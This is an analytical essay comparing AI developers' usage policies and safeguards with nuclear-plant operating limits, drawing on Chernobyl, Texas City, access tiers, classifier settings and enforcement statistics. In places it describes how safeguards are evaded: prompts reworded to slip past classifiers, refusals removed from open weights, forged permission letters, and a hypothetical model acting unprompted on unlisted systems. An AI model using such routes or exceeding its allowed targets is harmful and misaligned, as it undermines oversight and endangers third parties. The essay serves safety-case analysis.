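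Anthropic's policy of September 2025 forbids finding or exploiting weaknesses in computer systems "without authorization of the system owner". Of the three clauses, this one reads most like an operating rule. It sets a condition in a few words, and most security testers would agree on its meaning, although they might argue about who owns a server that several companies share. But compliance is hard to measure, and better wording won't change that, because Anthropic can read a request to attack a server but can't tell from the request whether the owner agreed.

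Some nuclear rules use inexact words. One typical rule in Trimble, for example, requires shielding for "all significant sources of radiation". The rule works because detailed operating instructions under it cover each shield and door. Trimble also warns against wording a rule so tightly that operators keep technically breaking it without affecting safety.

AI developers have a further reason to write broadly. Plant operators usually want the plant to stay safe, whereas some of a developer's customers will read the policy looking for a gap. If a policy prohibited attacks on "hospitals, power stations and banks", somebody could argue that it allowed attacks on airports. But a developer can have both a broad prohibition and a precise limit, as plants do. It can keep the broad clause in its contract, so that it can act against abuses nobody foresaw, and write a separate, measurable limit for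 the safety case.

### Permission and intent

Many clauses in usage policies depend on facts that the developer cannot observe. In the glovebox, anyone can see both the hazard and a breach of the rule by looking through the window and counting the canisters. With a cyber model, an authorised tester and an attacker may type the same request and receive the same code. The tester is authorised by an agreement between the customer and a third party, which the developer has never seen.

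Clauses about purpose have the same problem. A person who asks how a poison works may be writing a novel, treating a patient or planning a murder, and may lie about which. The developer might be able to make a good guess from the rest of the conversation, but cannot measure the person's purpose.

ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)* (August 2026) says that limits must refer to operational states that staff can verify. The IAEA wants each limit written so that it is clear whether a breach has occurred. Trimble saw no point in a rule that operators could show they had met only by a calculation after the event. With a clause about permission in an AI usage policy, the developer may not learn of a breach until even later, when the owner of a damaged system complains.

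The IAEA also requires operators to take a plant to a safe state without delay if they cannot tell, for whatever reason, whether it is within its limits. An AI developer that followed this rule literally would refuse every request for security testing in which permission was in doubt, which at present would be nearly all of them.

The developer could fairly object that the comparison is too harsh and that the rule shouldn't be copied blindly, because most security testers are honest and refusing them all would leave many systems with undiscovered weaknesses. But the safety case has to weigh the benefits of allowing this testing against the harms openly. The developer can't assume that a customer has permission just because nobody has shown otherwise.

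### Measuring something else instead

When engineers can't measure the quantity that matters, they may measure a related one instead, called a surrogate parameter. In the reactor example, coolant temperature was the surrogate for cladding temperature. ONR expects the safety case to justify any surrogate and to define unambiguously how it relates to the quantity that matters. Operators must be able to tell definitively whether they comply, receive adequate warning, and see clearly when a breach has occurred. If this requires a calculation, analysts must show that there is time to do it.

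As a surrogate for permission, the developer could ask each tester to upload a letter in which the system's owner agrees to the test. Checking for a letter is easy, but the result can be misleading.

In an invented example, customers request 10,000 tests a month and have permission for all but 100 of them. For 30 of those 100, the customer passes the check with a forged or outdated letter of permission. The developer's records then show a letter for every test run and no breaches, although 30 tests were run without permission. If 5% of the 9,900 legitimate requests arrive without a letter, the developer will also have turned away 495 legitimate tests.

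The error might not stay at 30, because people, unlike coolant, can change their behavior once they learn what a check looks for. Once dishonest customers know that a letter is enough, more of them will forge one. The developer would have to keep testing how reliably a letter shows that the owner gave permission, for example by telephoning a random sample of owners.

A surrogate can also mislead when everyone is honest. An owner may withdraw permission halfway through a test, or may have agreed to tests on a website without realising that it runs on another company's server. Some surrogates don't even rise and fall with what they are meant to measure. For example, the number of requests that a developer's monitoring software flags as suspicious will rise if misuse increases, but also if the software improves, and it will fall if attackers learn to avoid the words that trigger it.

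Engineers normally deal with an imperfect measurement by adding a margin. ONR asks for robust margins at radioactive waste stores because a problem could go unnoticed for years between inspections. The cyber model's limit of zero leaves no room for a margin, so the developer needs a better surrogate.

Control of the system is a better surrogate for permission than a letter. Internet companies often check that a customer controls a website by asking them to publish a code on it. An outsider with a forged letter could not do this, but an intruder who had already broken in could, and so could a junior employee with a password but no authority to approve a test. Requiring both the code and the letter would stop more impostors than requiring either alone, though someone could still provide both without having permission.

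### The cyber clause as a technical specification

The developer needs a list of systems for each customer before it can turn the usage policy's ban on unauthorised security testing into a full entry. Each list contains only systems for which the customer has supplied both a published code and the owner's letter. The entry might then look like this, with invented times.

| Field | Draft entry | Can the developer fill it in? |
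|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Whenever anyone, including the developer's staff, runs the model with tools that can reach other systems | Yes, if the developer hosts the tools |
| Limit | The model acts on no system outside the verified list | Yes, as a surrogate for permission |
| Condition A | The model acts on a system outside the list | Yes, if the developer can see the target |
| Action and time for A | Stop the model immediately, and inform the system's owner within 24 hours | The developer can stop the model, but has no analysis to support 24 hours |
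| Condition B | Staff cannot tell which system the model is acting on | Yes |
| Action and time for B | Pause the test immediately until they can | Yes |
| Condition C | The automatic check of targets stops working | Yes |
| Action and time for C | Restore the check within one hour, or suspend these tools for every customer | The developer can do either, but has no analysis to support one hour |
| Surveillance 1 | Compare the target of every action with the list | Only if the developer hosts the tools |
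| Surveillance 2 | Ask owners every 30 days whether their permission still stands | The developer can ask, but has no analysis to support 30 days |

Unlike the original clause, which bound the customer, this entry binds the developer. If the model accesses a connected system unprompted, or a staff member directs it to a system it shouldn't access, the developer has exceeded its own limit and has to act. The list should also catch an honest customer's mistake about the boundary of a test. It is less effective against a customer who lies, because one who controls the system and has a good enough forgery will get past it.

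The applicability field refers to tools because the developer can check which tools the model has. "During security testing" would have been more natural but harder to check, because a request to find a flaw in code looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or from the programmer who wrote the code. Staff at a fuel pool, by contrast, can easily tell whether someone is moving fuel.

ONR would want more detail on the checks, including what records staff must keep and who is responsible for each check. A developer could supply that in an afternoon. The invented times are much harder to justify. To defend the one hour in condition C, the developer would need to know the harm from suspending every tester and the extra risk from each hour without the check, the same two quantities as for the feed pumps. It could estimate the harm by asking its customers. The extra risk depends on how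 often the model goes outside the list and how much damage it does when that happens, and a developer that has only ever relied on the clause will have little data on either.

The largest gap is in the first surveillance requirement. In the example, customers reach the model through an API, and many of them will run its commands on their own computers. The developer then sees only the text exchanged with the model. A customer could give the target a false name in the conversation and substitute the real address afterwards. The IAEA expects every limit to have a check that verifies it, but the developer has no such check for these customers. The developer would have to host the tools itself before this entry could apply to them.

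## Choosing between a written rule, controlled access and an engineered barrier

A developer that hosts the model's tools can restrict the model to its list of verified systems either by telling customers and staff not to go outside the list or by having the software block commands to any other system. ONR would prefer the software block, and would expect a developer that relied on the instruction to explain why.

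### ONR's order of preference

ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) sets out what inspectors look for in a safety case. Principle EKP.5 ranks safety measures by type. The glovebox examples in this table are invented.

| Order | Type of measure | Glovebox example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passive: needs no control system, active equipment or person | A fixed frame with room for only one canister |
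| 2 | Automatic: equipment that starts by itself | A sensor that locks the door when one canister is inside |
| 3 | Manual: equipment that somebody must start | A lock that a worker operates on hearing an alarm |
| 4 | Administrative: people follow a rule | A procedure that allows one canister |
| 5 | Mitigation: limits the harm afterwards | Filters that catch radioactive material |

Each step down the ranking adds something that has to work when needed. An automatic lock needs a working sensor, and a manual one needs a worker who reacts in time. The procedure needs a worker who knows the rule, remembers it and is willing to follow it. Mitigation, such as filters, comes last because it doesn't prevent the accident. ONR ranks a design that avoids the hazard above all of these, for example one that keeps less plutonium in the building.

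A plant can use several types of control at once, and a glovebox with an automatic lock should still have a written rule. But ONR wants automatic equipment wherever protection has to be fast and reliable. It may accept a procedure where the demands are lower or staff have longer to respond.

According to ONR's *Procedure Design and Administrative Controls* (2022), a licensee that proposes an administrative measure should show in its safety case why no measure higher in the order is reasonably practicable. The safety case should also show that people can do what the measure requires, with evidence in proportion to the risk reduction claimed. ONR has put out for consultation a new edition of its principles, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), so a safety case should cite the edition it follows.

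ONR's approach would have an AI developer begin with passive measures and justify every step down towards a usage policy. It is natural to work in the opposite order, starting with the policy and asking what else is needed, because the policy usually exists before anyone starts on a safety case.

### The reactivity margin at Chernobyl

Unit 4 at Chernobyl, the Soviet reactor that exploded on 26 April 1986, had an important operating limit that only its staff enforced. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) covers this limit in detail. In it, the agency's safety advisers revised their 1986 account and reprinted the findings of two Soviet inquiries.

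Control rods absorb neutrons, so operators push them into a reactor's core to slow the chain reaction and pull them out to speed it up. The operating reactivity margin measured how much absorption the rods in the core were providing, counted in standard rods. Unit 4 had 211 rods, but at any time many were partly or fully withdrawn. Its procedures required the chief engineer's permission to run with a margin below 26. If the margin fell below 15, staff had to shut the reactor down.

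| Time | Margin, in standard rods |
|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | 31 |
| 25 April, 07:10 | 13.2 |
| 25 April, 15:20 | 16.8 |
| 25 April, 23:10 | 26 |
| 26 April, 01:22:30 | 8 (calculated after the accident) |

Staff kept the reactor running below the limit for more than six hours on 25 April. One Soviet inquiry, by a commission for the state safety regulator, assumed this was deliberate, although the program that calculated the margin was unreliable at the time because it left out 12 rods. The commission did not think this breach caused the accident, and a much more serious one followed that night.

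A low margin made the reactor unstable. Water boiled inside the core, and steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so extra steam could raise the power and boil more water. This feedback was stronger when fewer rods were in the core.

A low margin also undermined the emergency shutdown. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing section, and when a rod was fully withdrawn, water filled the space beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up before the absorbing section could slow it.

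Calculations after the accident showed how much the effect of an emergency shutdown depended on the margin. With a margin of about 30, it strongly reduced the reaction. At about 15, it had only a weak effect in the first six seconds, and at 7 it sped the reaction up for the first eight seconds. At 01:23:40, with the margin at about 8, an engineer pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later, instruments signalled that the power was too high and rising too fast. The IAEA's advisers think the rods were probably a decisive factor, but they don't claim to be certain what started the surge.

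The designers had not provided an alarm or an automatic shutdown for when the margin fell too low. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. An operator could instead read the depth of each partly inserted rod, correct for an uneven scale and add up the results. The advisers think the operator probably didn't know the margin during the critical part of the test.

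The commission concluded that the designers can't have fully understood how badly a low margin weakened the emergency shutdown, because it found it hard to believe that they would otherwise have relied on a written rule. It also said that, more generally, designers of these reactors had tended to leave protection to the operators when automatic protection would have meant shutting down and losing output, with "a deep faith in the operator's complete reliability".

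Nobody had explained to the operators why the limit mattered so much. They thought it helped them keep the power evenly spread through a very large core. The procedures didn't list the margin among the important parameters or mention that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

The designers had known about the fault in the rods since 1983, when tests revealed it at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Unit 4. The chief design engineer proposed another rule that would have let operators fully withdraw no more than 150 rods and required them to keep the rest at least half a metre inside the core. The plants never adopted it. It would have been inadequate anyway, because it would have allowed a margin of only three to five rods, according to the commission.

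After the accident the Soviet authorities raised the minimum margin to 30, but most of their other changes were to the reactors. They fixed extra absorbers in the core and reset the upper stops so that most rods started 1.2 metres inside it. They also added 24 fast emergency rods that act within 2.5 seconds; the old rods had taken 18 seconds to insert fully. Control rooms were to get a display of the margin.

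Soviet officials at first blamed the Chernobyl accident almost entirely on the staff. By 1992 the IAEA's advisers put much more weight on the reactor's design, though they still thought the operators had made serious misjudgements. Psychologists who studied the staff had found them typical of those at other Soviet plants, so replacing them would probably not have made relying on the rule much safer.

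According to an article in Nuclear Engineering International, the reactor's designers and the IAEA's experts give the margin too much weight. The experts themselves had some doubts about it as a measure, because staff could keep the margin above 15 and still leave the rods where they couldn't stop the reaction quickly.

In their first report, the IAEA's advisers urged designers to make plants that could withstand, as far as possible, both operators' mistakes and deliberate rule-breaking. AI developers have to expect deliberate violations far more often than Soviet reactor designers did.

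### AI measures on the same scale

| Measure | What it physically prevents | Nearest type in ONR's order |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy on a website | Nothing | Administrative |
| Click-through acceptance | Opening an account without ticking a box | Administrative |
| Identity check | Opening an account without documents that pass the check | Administrative, with software holding the gate |
| Vetted access | Use from any account that staff have not approved | Administrative, with software holding the gate |
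| Feature withheld from general release | Use of that feature from an ordinary account | Automatic |
| Classifier, a program that screens requests or answers | The forbidden requests that it recognises | Automatic |
| Trained refusal | The forbidden requests that the model recognises | Automatic, but less predictable |
| Capability that the model lacks | The use itself | Passive |

Ticking a box to accept a usage policy doesn't change what a user can do afterwards, although the record may help the developer in a dispute. An identity check does more to deter misuse, because people who have given their real names may expect the developer to trace it to them. But someone who has passed the check can still type any request.

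Vetted access combines human judgement with a software barrier. The server reliably blocks accounts that aren't on the approved list, but the list depends on the judgement of the people who compiled it. If staff approve a front company for a criminal group, the server will give the group access every time it logs in.

The classifiers and refusals rank high in the table because nobody has to start them. They are still much less dependable than automatic equipment in a plant, because someone may spend a week looking for wording that gets past them. ONR's order therefore helps a reviewer see what has to work for each measure to succeed, but the safety case still needs evidence of how often each measure succeeds.

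The table leaves out manual measures, such as an employee suspending an account after an alert. These may be too slow for a strong cyber model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos, the company's most capable line of models, took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows. An employee who reviewed the conversation the next morning would be too late to stop an overnight attack that used the exploit. By ONR's reasoning about fast protection, the developer needs an automatic barrier.

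### What the access tiers of 2026 prevent

In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5, which has the safeguards lifted in some areas, to a small group of companies that defend computer systems or provide infrastructure. These companies received it through Project Glasswing, a programme Anthropic runs with the US government.

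iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that the public version switches to a less capable model, Opus 4.8, when classifiers detect a prompt on biology, chemistry or cyber security. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that the classifiers would catch some harmless prompts.

An ordinary customer therefore can't open the Mythos version, but has access to the same underlying model. If the classifier misses a dangerous request, the stronger model receives it. Nuclear engineers prefer equipment that fails safe. A stricter design based on that principle would send every request on these subjects to the weaker model unless a check had cleared it, but more customers with harmless requests would get worse answers. A reviewer of the existing design should at least ask which model answers if the classifier stops working.

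Vetted access can extend to many organisations. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Project Glasswing had about 50 partners in April 2026, and that about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, were due to join. Anthropic also planned a separate programme for biologists, who would get Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber restrictions still on. Lifting only the safeguards that obstruct a group's work is a good principle for any tier, because a biologist who turns out to be untrustworthy then gets no extra help with breaking into computers.

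Anthropic's later release, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, limits that model to vetted organisations. It also invites security teams to apply to the Cyber Verification Program for advanced cyber capabilities on several models, including future ones, which ties permission to the customer more than to one model. Anyone who relied on this programme in a safety case would need to state whether approval for today's model is sufficient for a more capable one next year.

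Axios reported in June that OpenAI similarly gave unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners. Other customers can't get the unrestricted version by agreeing to OpenAI's terms.

For the hosted cyber model in the earlier example, vetting would make it harder for a customer to lie about being a security firm. It would do little about the other faults, such as an honest mistake about the boundary of a test or the model moving unprompted to a connected system. A thief who took over an approved account would also gain access to a model with fewer safeguards. The developer would still need software to block commands to unlisted systems.

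Under ONR's approach, the developer would have to explain why it had not gone further up the order. It could reasonably answer that making the model unable to find software flaws would remove the hazard but leave it without a product. It would find it harder to justify not hosting the tools and blocking unlisted targets, especially if only some customers needed to run the tools themselves. Letting anyone with a paid account use the full model would be hardest to justify, since Anthropic and OpenAI already vet customers for theirs. A small company might argue that vetting costs too much, but it would have to show this.

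Engineered barriers also have settings, and commercial pressure can affect them. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (1 September 2026) reported that Anthropic had adjusted its safeguards to intervene 85% less often on medical or biology questions, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Developers had complained about the interruptions, and the founder of a company that routes requests between models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions.

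These percentages can't show whether the barrier became weaker. Suppose a classifier intervened in 1,000 sessions, 900 of them harmless. A 60% cut removes 600 interventions. If all 600 were mistakes, the classifier has improved, but they could also include all 100 of the dangerous sessions. A safety case that relies on the classifier needs to include the number of dangerous requests that get through before and after the change.

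### When anyone can download the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of the measures in the middle of ONR's order. The developer's classifiers run on its own servers, so a downloaded copy has none unless the user installs some. Trained refusals come with the weights, but someone with modest skill can often remove them by training the model a little further. The developer can require an identity check before the download, but anyone who passes it can share a copy with people who haven't.

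After someone downloads the model, the licence is the developer's only remaining restriction. Misuse is otherwise limited only by what the model can't do and by factors outside the developer's control, such as the cost of computing power.

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early version of Meta's Llama to build a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT. Meta said that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it had no technical means of stopping the researchers. Outsiders knew about the work because the researchers had published a paper about it.

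Within days, Meta announced that it would let American national security agencies and their contractors use Llama. The policy for Llama 4, five months later, still had a general ban on military use. Meta had changed who had permission to use Llama, but an army with a copy of the weights could run the model as easily as before.

A licence can still influence companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect. Meta's rule for companies with more than 700 million monthly users probably works quite well, because there are very few of them and they are easy to find. The military ban is harder to enforce, because it applies to organisations that may be secret, in countries where Meta has little hope of enforcing a contract.

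The developer of an open-weight model should therefore assume in its safety case that somebody will attempt each forbidden use. The developer has to argue that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm, or that the harm would be tolerable. Before release, it has to make this argument and take any stronger measures that are reasonably practicable, because it can't recall downloaded copies. The operator of a hosted model can add a classifier later if it discovers a new danger.

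### Plant operators and AI users

A developer could object that nuclear plants routinely rely on administrative controls. The limit of one canister in the glovebox is a written rule, as are many of the limits in a reactor's technical specifications. If ONR accepts these, a reviewer might seem unfair to dismiss a usage policy because it depends on people following it.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepts administrative controls, such as written operating rules, only when they are well supported. It expects the people who work to those rules to be suitably qualified, trained and supervised. For important administrative controls, its human factors inspectors also expect evidence that the task is feasible, that the licensee has looked for likely errors and violations, and that staff have the time, equipment and information they need. The people who will use a procedure should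 help to design it. For the riskiest tasks, specialists should break the job into steps and examine how each could go wrong.

A plant's licensee knows its operators, chooses them, and can move them to other work. Almost all of them want the plant to stay safe, partly because an accident could hurt them. An AI developer may know little more about a customer than an email address and a payment card. It hasn't trained the customer, no supervisor is watching, and the customer may never have read the policy. A customer who uses the model to help attack a hospital is also unlikely to be harmed by the attack.

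The most important difference is motive. An operating rule mainly guards against mistakes by people who want to avoid them. An AI usage policy's ban on building weapons is aimed partly at people who want to build them, and they are the least likely to obey it. Nuclear sites also have adversaries, but they use fences, guards and locks rather than operating rules to prevent the theft of plutonium.

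Many violations of usage policies involve no ill intent. A small firm may use a model to give legal advice without realising that a lawyer has to review it. For such customers, a clear rule and a timely reminder could work much like a procedure in a plant. A developer could fairly claim that the policy has some benefit in these cases, but much less that its clause on weapons does.

Vetted customers are more accountable than the public but less so than plant operators. A security firm's testers are identifiable, professionally trained and supervised by a manager, and the firm could lose its access if one of them misbehaves. But that manager works for the firm and may care more about finishing a contract than about the developer's limits. The developer could ask for some of what ONR asks of a licensee, such as a list of named testers, proof of their training and a supervisor who answers for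 them.

The developer's own staff are the closest match to plant operators because the company hires, trains and supervises them, and few of them want to cause harm. A written rule for people who test a model with its safeguards off could be an administrative control if they know why the rule exists and can see when they are about to break it. The operators at Chernobyl were also trained and supervised, but they did not know the reasons for their rules and could not see when they were about to break them.

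## Detecting breaches and responding to them

At Chernobyl, the operators had a limit on the reactivity margin but could not read the margin quickly enough to keep to the limit. British nuclear licensees have to set each limit and plan how they will check that it is being met. An AI developer that relies on a usage policy in its safety case also needs to check for breaches, because it can respond only to those it finds.

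### What the checks have to show

ONR expects the instructions for each check to state what staff must look at, in what circumstances and how often, what result is acceptable, what they must record and who is responsible. For the plutonium glovebox, the instructions might require the shift supervisor to count the canisters at every handover, accept a count of no more than one, and sign a log. If the instructions didn't state the acceptable count, a supervisor could record two canisters every day and still be following them.

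How often staff check a limit depends on how quickly conditions can change. ONR suggests that they might formally record a temperature or pressure every hour, even if they also monitor it continuously, and confirm at each shift handover that safety equipment is available. For limits that apply only during a reactor's start-up, a few checks a year may be enough. ONR wants continuous monitoring wherever it is reasonably practicable, and a licensee that checks at intervals or works out compliance afterwards has to justify this in the safety case.

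Periodic checks can miss a breach. Suppose a vessel must stay below 80°C, its thermometer may read 2°C too low, and the temperature can rise by 3°C between hourly checks. If the thermometer reads 79°C, the vessel may already be at 81°C and could reach 84°C before the next check, even though the logged reading is within the limit. Staff should therefore act on any reading above 75°C, which leaves the kind of margin ONR asks for.

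People independent of those who made the records then have to evaluate them. They can catch false entries and see patterns over months that nobody would notice in one shift.

### What follows a breach

When a licensee finds a breach, ONR expects it to act promptly, notify the regulator where the rules require it, and have qualified people with enough authority investigate. The licensee must also take the breach into account in the safety cases for that facility and any others it runs. This is easy to neglect once the plant is back to normal, but the breach may have shown that an assumption in the analysis was wrong.

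The regulator, ONR, wants reporting thresholds set where a breach reflects a material loss of control, so that inspectors don't receive too many reports of small, routine excursions. Its interest in a reported breach depends on the possible consequences, how much control the licensee lost and how far the licensee was to blame. It also considers how long the breach went undiscovered and whether something similar had happened before.

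### The tower at Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Staff had been restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. The tower should have held a few feet of liquid at the bottom, but they pumped liquid in for about three hours without letting any out. The liquid spilled into the pipework at the top and escaped from a vent stack, and the vapour caught fire. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) published its final report two years later.

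The start-up procedure told operators to fill the tower until the level transmitter showed liquid at 50%, or about 6.5 feet. One alarm was set at 72% and a second, independent alarm at about 78%. BP had listed a safe operating limit for pressure in this tower, but none for a high liquid level. Operators therefore had no written account of what overfilling could do or how to recover from it.

The CSB examined computer records of 19 start-ups from April 2000 onwards, the last of which ended in the explosion. In 15 of them, including the last, the level in the tower rose past the top of the transmitter's range, about nine feet up, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. The level passed the high alarm point 65 times in all, and the tower ran for more than 50 hours with that alarm on. BP did not treat any of the 18 earlier start-ups as abnormal or investigate any of them.

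The operators filled the tower too high because the level swung up and down during most start-ups, and they knew that a very low level could damage the furnace that heated the liquid. Nobody had trained them on the danger of a very high level. The low-level alarm sounded only nine times in the same 19 start-ups, so they were avoiding the danger they knew about.

On the day of the accident, the transmitter gave readings that fell as the tower filled.

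| Time | Transmitter reading | Level this implied (feet) | Actual level (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of overnight filling | 99% | 8.95 | 13.3 |
| 11:16 | 93% | 8.65 | 67 |
| 11:50 | 88% | 8.4 | 98 |
| 12:42 | 80% | 8 | 140 |
| 13:04 | 78% | 7.9 | 158 |

The transmitter measured the level from the upward push of the liquid on a weight inside the instrument. Once liquid covered the weight completely, adding more did not raise the reading. Hot liquid is less dense and pushes up less, so the reading dropped as the furnace heated the tower. The operator at the control board believed the reading because he expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up. The second alarm had failed, and he took its silence as confirmation. A glass gauge on the tower was too dirty to read.

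The first alarm did work. It sounded at 3:09 in the morning and stayed on until the explosion ten hours later, but crews expected it to be on during a start-up. Operators can't use an alarm that routinely sounds during start-ups to identify a dangerous one. ONR tells licensees to manage standing alarms so that staff still respond to genuine ones, and to fix the underlying defects as soon as is reasonably practicable.

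The day before the start-up, a supervisor told technicians to stop testing the critical alarms because there was no time, then initialled the procedure as if they had finished. Staff had also reported the faulty transmitter, but supervisors had postponed the repair until afterwards. The CSB concluded in its preliminary findings that BP should not have started the tower when its level indicator, level alarm and control valve were known to be faulty.

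An independent evaluation of the records could have exposed much of this. The data on earlier start-ups were available to managers, but engineers and supervisors told the CSB they were unaware of the deviations. BP had set up a programme to record how often and how long its units ran outside their limits, but it had no high-level limit for this tower, and nobody had ever switched on its reports to managers.

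The operator could also have worked out that the tower was filling up by comparing the flow in with the flow out, but BP's control system showed the two flows on different screens and didn't calculate the difference. Nine months later, staff at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled another distillation tower during a start-up, after a newly installed level transmitter failed.

The 50% instruction had stopped working as a limit long before 2005, because crews broke it in most start-ups and nothing happened. A clause in a usage policy can stop working in the same way if customers break it every day without consequence, so a developer would need to know how often they break it.

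### What ban totals measure

Anthropic publishes enforcement figures every six months on its Transparency Hub. It reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (August 2025 update) and 1.45 million in the second half (January 2026 update). For January to June 2026, it reported 11.4 million, nearly eight times the previous half-year's total (Anthropic, 2026).

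This doesn't show that misuse grew eightfold. Anthropic may have gained customers or improved its detection, or a few people may have opened accounts in bulk. Anthropic may also have changed which bans it counts. In August 2025 it described bans as a response to violations of its usage policy, but from January 2026 it also included violations of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic doesn't break down the total, so an account banned for building malware counts the same as one banned for being in a restricted region.

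Anthropic also reports that users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and that it overturned 42,000 bans. That is about 11% of appeals, compared with about 4% in the second half of 2024. These figures help show how often the company bans people by mistake, although most banned users don't appeal. They don't show how many violators it misses. When it launched the hub, Anthropic called its first set of figures a starting point. That set also covered child-safety reports and government requests for data, and all of its figures count things the company already knew about.

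To get from bans to compliance, a reviewer needs two more numbers. Let N be the number of accounts, B the number that the developer correctly bans for breaking the policy, and d the detection rate, meaning the share of all violating accounts that it catches. Then

compliance rate = 1 − B ÷ (d × N)

Suppose a developer has 100 million accounts and correctly bans one million. If it catches half of all violators, there are two million violators and the compliance rate is 98%. If it catches one in 20, there are 20 million and the rate is 80%. Anthropic publishes neither its number of accounts nor its detection rate on the hub, so nobody can work out the compliance rate from its ban totals.

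A developer could estimate its detection rate by having staff or contractors open ordinary accounts, make requests that the policy forbids, and count how many the system catches. This resembles the alarm testing that the supervisor at Texas City cut short. The estimate could be wrong, because real attackers may behave in ways the testers did not think of.

Another way to estimate how many violating accounts go unnoticed is to compare two sources of detection. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes automated detection and user reports for the services that law covers. Suppose that in one month automated detection finds 400 violating accounts, users report 300, and 60 accounts are on both lists. Automated detection caught 60 of the 300 accounts that users reported, or 20%. If it caught the same share of all violating accounts, the 400 it found imply a total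 of 2,000. The two sources together found 640, so 1,360 went unnoticed.

Ecologists use this method to count fish, but it can undercount people who try to stay off both lists. A criminal group working privately with a model will not report itself, and if it is also good at avoiding automated detection, the true total is higher than 2,000. The estimate is still better than none, as long as the safety case treats it as a minimum.

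The developer could also review a random sample of conversations, including ones that no detector flagged. If reviewers find no violations in n conversations, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ n. A clean sample of 10,000 would put the rate below 0.03%, but in a service with a billion conversations that could still mean almost 300,000 violations. Random sampling therefore works better for common abuses than for rare catastrophic ones, and reviewers still can't tell whether a security tester has permission. Customers may object to strangers reading their conversations, so the developer would probably have to automate most of the review.

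Anthropic's child-safety figures show how much detection depends on the method. In the first half of 2026, the company made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American body that collects them. About 84% came from matching uploads against a list of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material. The counts alone aren't enough to tell whether new images are less common among Anthropic's users or the classifier misses more of them.

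### Misuse reports and the transparency index

Developers also publish accounts of individual cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* covers several from 2026. In one, Anthropic said that two people, whom it described as undergraduates in Hunan, China, directed groups of AI agents against roughly 50 organisations and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. In another, a single subscriber used Claude to engineer a surveillance platform.

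These reports include details that a total number of bans doesn't, such as who was harmed and what the model contributed. An analyst could use them to add faults to a safety case or to check whether its estimate of the worst misuse is too low. But they cover only cases that Anthropic found and chose to publish, so they don't show what share of misuse is detected.

Outside researchers have tried to compare what developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual assessment, adds indicators on usage data and monitoring. The researchers scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).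 IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

The researchers changed the indicators between editions and made some harder, so the fall partly reflects a stricter test. Exame also reports that companies were disclosing less about how people use their models after release and what the effects are. A safety case would need this information to support an assumption about use.

The index measures what a company discloses, so a high score would not show that its policy works. For example, the 2023 edition gave a developer points for explaining how it enforced its usage policy, telling users why it had acted against them, and letting them appeal. A developer could earn all of those points without knowing how many violations it had missed.

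### An espionage campaign that took time to find

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. It published its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, on 13 November 2025.

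Anthropic investigated for ten days after detecting the activity. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. It disclosed the activity publicly about two months after detecting it. The response was fairly complete when measured against ONR's list of duties, since it included action, notification, investigation and a published account that others could learn from.

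The public account gives no date for the group's first use of Claude in the campaign, so the time from first activity to the first ban is unknown. That period matters more to the victims than the ten days that followed. ONR, which looks at how long a breach went undiscovered, would also want to know its length. The limit on unauthorised intrusions in the cyber example was zero, and the group broke into several organisations before Anthropic noticed the activity or during the investigation.

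A developer might have good reason not to ban every suspicious account immediately, since a ban could warn the attackers before investigators had found their other accounts. A reactor operator working to a technical specification, though, would have set the length of any such delay in advance.

### Images that everyone could see

xAI's acceptable use policy, in force from January 2025, forbade "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and sexualising children. Late in December 2025, X, the social network in the same group as xAI, made it easier to edit posted photographs with Grok, xAI's model. Users asked for sexualised versions of pictures of real people, and Grok's account on X posted many of the results in public.

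The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced on X in the 11 days from 29 December. It estimated that about three million of the 4.6 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 appeared to show children. Sampling from all the images let an outside group estimate how many of these there were, which a ban total can't show because it includes only the cases someone caught.

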